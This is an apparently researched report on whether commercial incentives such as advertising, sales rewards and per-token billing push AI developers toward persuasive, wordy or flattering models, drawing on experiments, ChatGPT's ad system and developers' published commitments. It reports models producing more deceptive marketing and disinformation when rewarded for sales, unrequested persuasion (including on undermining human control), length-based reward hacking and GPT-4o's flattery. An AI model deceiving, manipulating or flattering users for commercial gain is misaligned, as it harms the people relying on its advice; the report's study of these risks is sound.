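El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The 14.0% is also a relative increase. If each model wrote one pitch per product, the number of misleading pitches rose from about 23 to about 27, which could easily be chance. El and Zou ran the check three times with similar results, but this shows only that the checker was consistent, and the result might not hold for other products. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by a larger percentage, although its sales hardly improved.

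The same method produced larger changes when the models wrote social media posts about news stories. After learning from posts and comments, Qwen won 57.5% of comparisons, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama won 52.4%, but its share of posts containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Both models produced more disinformation in a third task, writing campaign statements for election candidates.

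Some of the models became less truthful despite instructions to stay truthful. This is likely because the simulated audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't penalize false claims. Real shoppers can return a bottle that doesn't keep drinks cold, but a developer that rewarded only the initial sale wouldn't count the return. People did share some of the simulated shoppers' taste, preferring a trained Llama's product description to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

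### Persuading real people

Much larger experiments have used human audiences from the start. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The persuasive effect was the difference in average final rating between people a model had tried to persuade and a control group.

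The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the highest-scoring one, much as Chai's app did to lengthen conversations.

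Imitation added only 0.26 points to the persuasive effect, which was not statistically significant. Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.32 points. It raised the effect of the small Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. But it reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, whereas imitation increased that share by 4.89. Choosing replies this way didn't change the chatbot itself, but a developer could change it by using the same reward model in reinforcement learning.

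Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, which seems to explain much of the loss of accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Telling the largest Llama model to fabricate information led it to make more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive.

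The researchers also estimated how a chatbot would behave if it combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation, compared with fewer than one for the average chatbot in the experiments.

The comparison most relevant to frontier training is between two versions of GPT-4o, because OpenAI trained both itself. The August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76, but the newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two as equal in size, so a change in post-training probably caused these differences. The comparison does not show what OpenAI rewarded. Training the model to give fuller answers, because users liked them, might have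 made it more persuasive unintentionally.

Imitation worked better in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), in which Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B in three stages. The model had refused instructions to write more persuasively, so they first trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which overcame its refusals. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, so that it would learn to prefer the one that had changed more minds.

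The researchers had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. Texts from the conspiracy-trained model moved opinions by an average of 0.103 on the study's scale. After training on persuasive arguments, the average shift was 0.178, or 73% higher. The final stage raised it only to 0.185, not a significant gain, perhaps because the pairs came from the same collection of arguments. The researchers measured opinion change, so it is unclear from this study whether accuracy fell.

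It is unclear why imitation helped in one study and not the other. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were already instructed to persuade and could respond to objections, so they may have had less to learn from examples. Dalmiere and colleagues used fixed texts, did not preregister their study, and found GPT-4 no more persuasive than a neutral text. Their result should be replicated before anyone concludes that examples of good arguments are enough.

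### Persuasion that nobody requested

Training a model on honest sales copy might make it start arguing with people who want information. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Emergent Persuasion* by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 one-sided arguments for harmless claims, after removing 280 deceptive ones. The arguments came from a collection that Anthropic assembled to study persuasion, which Dalmiere's team also used.

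The researchers then tested the model with simulated users who doubted various claims, without instructing it to persuade anyone. The table shows how often it tried to persuade the user.

| Kind of claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
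| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

For example, when a user doubted that fresh juice tasted better than bottled juice, the original model discussed both sides, while the trained model insisted that fresh juice was better. The trained model was trying to persuade, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone would have believed it. The training was also extreme, because it consisted of three passes through one-sided arguments with no examples of balanced discussion. A developer could include both kinds of example and teach the model when each is appropriate.

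### From small models to frontier training

A frontier developer would combine a reward for persuasion with others for accuracy, safety and following instructions, any of which might limit the harm. The persuasion reward might also make its model only slightly more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model to choose replies from commercial models, persuasion rose by an average of only 0.63 points. They suggest the gain was small because these models' replies are more alike.

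The audiences were unusual as well. A simulated shopper never has to pay for the product or live with it. The British participants were paid volunteers, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than most people would spend discussing a policy with a chatbot meant to change their mind. Most of these experiments were about politics, and people may give up a mild preference for one bottle over another more easily than an opinion on immigration.

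But small experiments could also underestimate the effect. El and Zou made only one pass through their training data. A developer with access to a large shop's sales data could update its model every few hours, as Cursor does with programmers' edits, and find tactics that no simulation had suggested.

### Telling an ordinary model to sell

Marketers can use existing models to persuade customers without waiting for developers to train them for it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 American readers each chose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

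| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

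The last column shows the share of books participants identified as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. Choosing at random would have produced a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with an assistant made little difference to how often participants chose sponsored books, but instructing the assistant to persuade them more than doubled the rate. The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, but that drop could have been chance. Hiding the sales effort made it less effective, though it still influenced far more people than noticed it.

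The assistants wrote longer descriptions of sponsored books, averaging 67 extra words when they were openly instructed to persuade. They tailored their praise to the reader and raised doubts about the other books, but rarely made things up. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the assistant described the alternatives flatly or warned people off them. The researchers did not control which tactics the models used, so they could not establish how much each one contributed.

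Without an instruction to persuade, the descriptions of sponsored and other books hardly differed in length or tone. This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems, because the researchers had designed that version to use the books' original descriptions. The result shows that a model can put sponsored books first without producing a sales pitch, but not how it would describe sponsored products without that constraint.

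Participants seemed fairly content with their choices. When offered a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the group, and the differences were not significant. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share keeping it fell by about 5 percentage points among those who had talked to a persuasive assistant. People might object more if an assistant had steered them toward an expensive phone or a bad loan.

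All five models complied with the instruction, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between them. But only about 80 people used each model under each set of instructions, so the study could have missed even a gap of 15 percentage points between two models. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a developer's customer mix affects how well its model sells to users.

The experiment weakens one commercial reason for training a model to persuade. If a retailer can get a good salesperson by adding a few lines to a model's instructions, it has little reason to pay for special training. It mainly needs a model that follows instructions, as do banks and software firms. Sales could still shape training if the retailer sent its sales figures back to the developer and the developer used them as a reward signal, as in El and Zou's experiment but with real customers.

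### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. They appear to adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages, and that it would keep ads away from topics such as health and politics.

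Suppose someone on the free plan asks how to package a steel water bottle for sale. ChatGPT writes an answer, and a separate system looks for an advertisement to put below it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how this system works:

1. It turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, and uses them to find possible advertisements.
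2. A language model with its own post-training interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Further checks assess relevance and likely engagement, and apply advertisers' budgets and OpenAI's rules.
4. An auction decides which advertisement appears and what it costs.
5. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and a final check can still block the advertisement.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid *b* by a relevance score *q* and picks the highest result. The winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up:

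$$\text{price} = \frac{b_{\text{runner-up}} \times q_{\text{runner-up}}}{q_{\text{winner}}}$$

If a packaging firm bids $4 per click with a relevance of 0.8, its score is 3.2. A holiday company that bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4 scores only 2. The packaging firm wins and pays $2.50 per click (2 ÷ 0.8). An advertiser can therefore beat a higher bidder by being more relevant to the conversation.

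How advertisers pay affects what OpenAI would gain from a change in ChatGPT's behaviour. Prices started at around $60 per thousand views and fell toward $25, according to the anonymous guide *How do ChatGPT ads work?*. At $25, OpenAI earns 2.5 cents per view, so it earns more when more replies carry advertisements. But most campaigns are now priced per click or aim for outcomes such as purchases, as OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). At $4 per click, OpenAI would earn the same 2.5 cents per view if one viewer in 160 clicked. With per-click pricing, it would gain more from conversations that leave people ready to buy than from long, aimless ones.

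OpenAI is also trying formats that bring advertisements closer to the conversation. In October it announced a test of picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users click an advertisement to talk to an agent sponsored by a business. Users choose to start that conversation, but Salvi's experiment suggests that knowing the agent has something to sell may not protect them much from persuasion.

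### OpenAI's promise and two objections

Before the ad tests began, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles. One is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Another commits the company to putting users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The other three cover privacy, users' control over ads, and OpenAI's mission.

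Keeping the advertising system separate supports the promise about answers, because nothing in the published design would make ChatGPT recommend the packaging firm's boxes if the firm raised its bid. But OpenAI's staff could still consider advertising revenue when they choose between two versions of ChatGPT, and none of the principles mentions training. OpenAI does promise to optimise answers for helpfulness. If that promise also covers training, it would rule out using advertising revenue as a reward signal.

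In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude would not carry ads and explained why. It argued that if a person mentioned having trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would explore possible causes, such as stress, while an assistant that depended on ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic said that even clearly separate ads would encourage a company to keep people chatting, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. It promised to explain its reasons if it ever changed this policy.

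Anthropic's argument is about incentives, and it did not show that advertising had changed any model. The decision also cost Anthropic little, because most of its revenue comes from businesses. It publicised the policy with Super Bowl commercials in which chatbots slipped sales pitches into personal advice. Altman called the commercials dishonest, since OpenAI's principles forbid such ads, and said OpenAI wanted to serve people who could not pay for a subscription.

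Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over advertising when the company began testing it. In an essay for the New York Times, she wrote that she didn't consider advertising immoral and expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles. She worried that later ones would not, because OpenAI was building a business that would give it strong reasons to override its own rules. She compared its promises to Facebook's promises about users' control of their data. She argued that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears and relationships partly because they believed it had no other agenda. She suggested charging businesses more to pay for free access, and giving independent overseers real power over how companies use conversations.

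OpenAI has publicly responded to this kind of criticism by saying that it will keep its principles as the business grows. Its launch post listed independent answers among the things that "will always remain true". OpenAI also argued in January that its subscription and business sales were already strong, so advertising would be one of several sources of income. That has been true so far. Advertising still brings in very little of OpenAI's revenue, so the company has not yet faced the choice that Hitzig's prediction was about, between its principles and a large part of its income.

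### Have advertisements changed the answers?

Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads* comes closest to claiming that marketers and advertisers have pushed models toward persuasion. Seer, a marketing agency, tracks how often ChatGPT mentions its clients' brands. It reported that the pattern of mentions began to change on 1 December 2025, before OpenAI announced ads on 16 January. The timing alone is weak evidence of a link to advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December and was under pressure to improve ChatGPT quickly, so it had other reasons to change how ChatGPT chose and cited sources. Paid advertisements did not appear until February.

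OpenAI reported in March that advertisements had not affected its measures of users' trust. This suggests that people don't mind the advertisements, but it is poor evidence that the answers are independent of them. In Salvi's experiment, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when an assistant with explicit instructions to persuade was steering them, so trust could stay high even if the answers had changed. NYU Stern notes that without access to the training data and methods, users cannot check whether a developer has subtly tuned a model to favour one product.

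Outsiders could test whether advertising affects a model's answers by putting the same questions to accounts with and without advertisements. This would miss a change made in training, because both accounts might use the same model. Following brands over time would test for such a change better. Suppose ChatGPT mentions a group of brands in 20% of relevant answers before they start advertising and in 26% after a model update. If similar brands that never advertised went from 20% to 24% over the same period, advertising might account for the 2-point difference. Brands that buy advertisements may also be getting more press coverage, so researchers would need many brands and several updates. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

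### Has any developer trained a model to persuade for its customers?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have trained its main model to be more persuasive because marketers or advertisers wanted it. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the nearest documented case, a custom language model that nominates advertisements for ChatGPT. OpenAI built it to serve an advertising business, so in that sense advertisers' money has influenced post-training. But it matches advertisements to conversations, and a different model writes ChatGPT's answers.

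OpenAI has also said that it trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the professional conventions of several fields, including sales. But a model could learn to lay out a sales presentation properly without learning to persuade buyers. Independent researchers measured a large increase in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company intended it, noticed it or would have wanted it.

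How much to conclude from the lack of a known case depends on how likely such a case would be to come to light. If a developer had trained for persuasion, and the chance of outsiders learning about it is *d*, then hearing nothing should multiply the odds that it happened by

$$1 - d$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular developer has done this. If leaks and disclosures would reveal it 90% of the time, finding no such evidence should lower their estimate to about 1%. If the chance of discovery is only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 8%. The 20% figure is probably more realistic, because developers rarely publish their reward signals or training mixes.

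There is reason to doubt that marketers have had much influence, since they spend far less on AI than programmers do and can already get a persuasive model by asking for one. This makes training for persuasion less likely, but direct evidence that it isn't happening would have to come from an audit of the reward signals, or from a persuasion test repeated on each new version with scores that stayed flat. Outsiders could run the persuasion test, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but a rise in scores would not show whether any customer had asked for it.

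## Does payment by volume reward models for producing more content?

Financial incentives are more likely to affect the length of a model's answers than their persuasiveness, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and every extra word adds to their bill.

### What a longer answer earns

Developers that charge by use count the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output), and charge more per output token. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose a marketer sends 300 tokens of notes and asks why a steel water bottle is selling badly.

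| | 500-token answer | 1,500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from input | 0.24 cents | 0.24 cents |
| Revenue from output | 2 cents | 6 cents |
| Total | 2.24 cents | 6.24 cents |

A company that makes a million such requests a month would pay $22,400 for short answers and $62,400 for long ones. Customers also pay for reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working on a problem and the reader may never see. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the output for the 500-token answer would cost 22 cents.

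A longer answer helps the developer if the developer has spare computing power and the customer accepts the higher bill. If profit per answer is proportional to length, tripling the length raises profit in the short run unless the developer loses at least two thirds of its requests. But a customer with a fixed budget will spend the same amount and get fewer answers.

Long answers also become less attractive to a developer when computing power runs short. Suppose a developer can produce 1.5 million output tokens in the next minute, and customers want more than that. It can sell 3,000 short answers or 1,000 long ones. It earns $60 for the output either way, but the short answers serve three times as many requests. Anthropic has faced such shortages. It buys more expensive short-term computing power when demand or research needs exceed its long-term supply, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic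 Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

Subscribers notice longer responses because they use up their usage limits faster. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cut the price of rereading stored text from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens, which helped only customers who pay by the token. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) reports that some subscribers to Anthropic's Max plans complained that they were using up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes.

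A bill can grow even when the model writes the same text. According to Anthropic's pricing page, as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for Claude 4.7 and later models produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. An answer that used to count as 500 tokens would now count as about 650, an increase that customers would miss if they compared only the price per token.

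### Judges prefer longer answers

Models would probably have become wordier even if nobody had charged by the token. Length bias is the tendency of human and machine judges to prefer longer answers even when the extra text doesn't improve them. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that human judges may unconsciously associate length with quality or completeness. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score longer answers higher, and reinforcement learning then makes such answers more common.

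In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this mattered by training versions of Llama-7B, a small open model, on three collections of preference data. They compared answers of similar length from before and after reinforcement learning to see how much of the improvement in reward remained. They also repeated the training with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length.

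| Source of preferences | Average length before and after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging answers to general questions | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Votes on technical answers | 203 to 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Machine-made preferences about conversations | 59 to 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

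Rewarding length alone worked about as well as using a reward model meant to identify helpful answers, as measured by win rates against the original model, before reinforcement learning. The judges were language models, which may favour longer answers, but they didn't simply pick the longer text. On the general questions, the length-only method won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% with answers averaging 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the training also made the answers more descriptive.

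When the researchers balanced the data for general questions so that longer answers were no longer preferred more often, the link between length and reward almost disappeared. But the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests it had learned little about these answers apart from their length.

Tests with automatic judges had the same problem. AlpacaEval asks a language model to choose between a new model's answer and a standard one, so a developer could raise its score by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes. It fits a formula to the judge's choices, which in simplified form is

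$$P(\text{new model wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m + t + b\Delta)}}$$

*m* represents the model's quality, *t* the request, Δ the difference in length, and *b* how strongly length affects the judge's choice. Setting Δ to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Suppose a model wins 60% of the time, so the three terms add up to about 0.41. If length contributes 0.3 of that, the corrected win rate is about 53%. The correction raised the agreement between AlpacaEval's ranking and LMArena's, which is based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that length had influenced the automatic judge more than it influenced human voters.

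Some of the preference for length is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often want explanations and supporting evidence, which take space, and sometimes ask for a longer answer. A correction that treats all length as padding will therefore make some answers worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which two such corrections more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people preferred the longer response. It also reports that length bias remains in the best current reward models, so several years of attempts have not fixed it.

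### Why reasoning grew longer

Output still grew after automatic checks replaced the judge in much of training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote much longer reasoning as training went on, even though its scoring rules gave no points for length. Working through more steps and checking them helped it reach correct answers, and the rules did not penalize the extra tokens.

The training algorithm may have added some unnecessary length. In its original form, GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, spread the reward or penalty for an answer over all the tokens in it. If an answer has an advantage *A* (its score compared with other attempts at the same problem) and *n* tokens, the adjustment for each token is roughly proportional to

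$$\frac{A}{n}$$

A wrong answer with 4,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the penalty per token of an equally wrong answer with 1,000 tokens. On problems that a model often fails, this makes it more likely to keep giving long wrong answers than short ones. Zichen Liu and colleagues pointed this out in 2025 and removed the division by length, which made wrong answers shorter without lowering the model's accuracy. Developers can also subtract a penalty for effort from the reward, as Cursor does for Composer.

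Customers can now pick an effort setting that controls how long many models reason. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Fable at its highest setting wrote 275 million tokens across a set of tasks, while the median for models in a similar price range was 72.8 million. At $40 per million, that output alone would cost $11,000. Fable also read about 100 tokens for every one it wrote, because an agent repeatedly rereads files and its own earlier work. A developer's revenue from agents therefore depends heavily on how many steps they take, and customers can't judge that number from the length of the final report.

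Paying for more reasoning doesn't always buy better work. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Fable cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "High" setting and $44.70 at "Max", yet Max scored lower than the cheaper "Xhigh" setting. Anthropic published these figures in its own system card. It also recommends Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token, for most coding and office work. A company trying to sell as many tokens as possible would have little reason to publish those results or recommend the cheaper model.

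### Customers push back on the bills

Businesses complained about the cost of AI in 2026. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, an AI consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Altman called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported that some organisations had already cut back, and predicted that Anthropic would put Claude Code's cost efficiency ahead of new capabilities in the near term.

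Changes in billing have made the problem more visible. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic used to sell large companies seats at a fixed $40 or $200 a month, then moved them to a cheaper seat with separate charges for use. Because these customers now pay for the extra output of a wordy model, Anthropic has more reason to produce long output, and customers have more reason to object to it.

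A careful buyer would look at the cost of finished work. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) multiplies the cost of one attempt by the expected number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, this is

$$\text{cost per finished task} = \frac{\text{input tokens} \times \text{input price} + \text{output tokens} \times \text{output price}}{p}$$

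PitchBook's typical task uses 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens per attempt, which would cost 96 cents with Fable 5.2 and 48 cents with Opus 5.5 before any discounts. If Fable succeeded 90% of the time and Opus 40%, a finished task would cost about $1.07 with Fable and $1.20 with Opus. A developer can win such a customer by making its model more reliable, reducing the number of tokens it uses, or cutting the price.

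Prices also fell. The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts* reported that OpenAI had cut some prices by up to 80%, and that Anthropic then cancelled a planned 50% increase for its mid-range model, Sonnet 5. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that price reductions in new model versions and contractual discounts had lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. Without the reductions, it would have grown by about $6 billion if customers had used the models just as much, but they would probably have used them less, because lower prices encourage use. Cheaper tokens can therefore increase total output even if each answer gets shorter.

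Developers now advertise brevity. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens". Prices give a rough check on this claim. On one test of professional work, Astra cost less than a third as much per task as its predecessor, but OpenAI had cut its main token prices by only 20% and the price of rereading stored text by 60%. Even if all the spending had been on stored text, Astra would have had to use at least a sixth fewer tokens to reach that cost, and the actual reduction was probably larger.

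OpenAI may have gone too far in saving tokens. Using data from a service that has coding agents compete on the same real tasks, *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (micjm, 2026) found that both GPT-6.2 models wrote and reasoned less relative to their opponents than earlier versions had, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained that the models abandoned tasks too soon, but also that they got stuck in unproductive loops. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed changes it made in the last few days before launch. Too little reasoning would explain the abandoned tasks better than the loops, so saving tokens is at most part of the explanation for the complaints.

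### Video makers and the end of Sora

Video is the clearest case of creators wanting content in volume. Google cut the price of its Veo 3 video model from 75 to 40 cents per second in September 2025. At that price, an eight-second clip of a water bottle cost $3.20, hundreds of times as much as an 80-word description of the bottle. A marketer who made ten clips and kept one would have paid $32 for it. Sellers of video therefore earn money from failed attempts. However, a model that needed two attempts would attract customers from one that needed ten.

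OpenAI's Sora app, launched on 30 September 2025, let people make short AI videos for free and scroll through other people's. Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, said it passed a million downloads in under five days. A month after the launch, he called its economics unsustainable, and OpenAI started selling additional videos to heavy users. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that people had spent about $1.4 million in the app by late January 2026, less than Anthropic earns in a year from an average large customer. In March, OpenAI announced that it would close the app, as it turned to coding and business products.

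Sora's early popularity shows that many people wanted to make videos when it was free, but few wanted to pay. OpenAI gave up on it within six months, partly because each video used computing power that the company could sell to businesses. Meta, which launched a similar feed called Vibes five days before Sora, had more reason to keep a free feed going because it can sell advertisers the attention a feed attracts. Revenue from creators therefore gives OpenAI only a weak reason to train models to produce more content, while at Meta advertisers could create that demand.

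### Customers, judges or training methods?

Judges' preference for longer answers best explains padded chat answers. This bias appeared in experiments where nobody sold tokens, and in preferences collected from people who had nothing to gain from a longer answer. Training methods explain more of the growth in reasoning length, since R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer without human judges and without its developer having a significant business selling tokens to programmers. Customers sometimes want longer reasoning and choose a high effort setting to get it, but when they see the bill they mostly push developers to use fewer tokens.

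Billing by volume could still make developers slower to fix wordiness that began for other reasons. An analyst interviewed by Morningstar said that customers were using more tokens per task and that the added cost increased Anthropic's revenue. A developer that knew its agent often reread files unnecessarily might put off fixing this if customers hadn't noticed. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing Claude models released before and after Anthropic moved large companies to metered billing. They could give the models the same tasks at comparable effort settings and count the tokens each needed for a correct result. If Claude became less efficient than rivals whose billing had stayed the same, that would be a reason to suspect the billing.

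## Do safety commitments hold when customers want something else?

Even if a developer stood to gain from flattering or persuasive answers, it could decline to train for them because it had promised not to. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such promises.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec bars the company's models from adopting goals beyond their instructions, including raising revenue or upselling for OpenAI. It also tells them not to flatter people and, since October 2025, to support users' ties with other people and not encourage dependence on the chatbot. If a marketer who writes two product descriptions a month asks ChatGPT whether to move from a $20 monthly plan to a $200 one, ChatGPT should advise against it under these rules, although the upgrade would bring OpenAI another $180 a month.

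OpenAI also makes promises about its own conduct. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that some commitments concern "training intent and deployment constraints", which nobody can measure directly from a model's answers. One is the promise to optimise for users' benefit and not for revenue. Another is the promise never to use system messages (a model's standing instructions) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That second promise does not cover a retailer that builds a shopping assistant on an OpenAI model and writes the instructions itself.

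Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them. It accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a marketer who asks for a bottle description probably doesn't want a writing lesson, but one who has said they want to write better might. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

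The constitution says Claude should weigh legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause Anthropic. Beyond that, Anthropic's interests should get no special weight when Claude informs or advises people, so Claude should help a journalist with a critical story about Anthropic as readily as with one about any other company. The constitution also says that commercial success pays for Anthropic's mission, but that Anthropic does not want Claude to value that success for its own sake.

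The constitution is mostly about Claude's conduct. It is less direct than OpenAI's promise about which reward signals the company's staff may use.

### How the promises enter training, and what would show a breach

OpenAI has trained its reasoning models on written safety rules using a method it calls deliberative alignment. A model given the relevant rules writes answers and reasoning that refers to those rules. OpenAI then removes the rules from the requests and trains on these examples, so the model has to learn the rules. In reinforcement learning, a judge model that can read the rules scores further answers. Anthropic has Claude produce much of the training material: conversations in which its constitution matters, answers that fit the constitution, and rankings of possible answers.

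In both cases the document becomes one source of reward among several. A signal that rewards flattery can outweigh a rule against it, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. The model was violating OpenAI's Model Spec, though OpenAI had not intended this.

Outsiders can test for a breach in behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a collection of difficult prompts that the company began gathering to measure how well its models follow each principle. An independent test for commercial bias could use matched questions. Researchers would describe a person with light needs and ask whether to upgrade, naming ChatGPT in half the questions and a rival's service in the other half. With *n* questions in each half and a share *p* of answers recommending the upgrade, chance alone typically moves the gap between the halves by about

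$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 questions in each half and *p* near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap in OpenAI's favour would be hard to attribute to chance. The gap would still need some care to interpret, because one service might actually be the better buy.

A breach of the promise about training intent is much harder to show. The evidence would be a reward signal built on sales, or a message in which a manager chose the worse of two models because it kept people online. OpenAI's wording also leaves it some room, because the company renounces "non-beneficial" time on its site and decides for itself which time is beneficial. Since OpenAI treats people's return to ChatGPT as a sign that the product is useful, it could train a model to bring them back more often and believe it was keeping its word.

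### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

Developers also publish frameworks for severe risks, which set out the capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical and promised not to release any that stayed above medium after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion.

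In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracked. It limited the list to risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it would handle persuasion through a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and the Model Spec. OpenAI's autumn 2026 safety document for GPT-6.2 still leaves persuasion off the list.

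Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro two months later and reported that it had not reached this threshold. Anthropic lists capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research, and studies election integrity separately from these thresholds.

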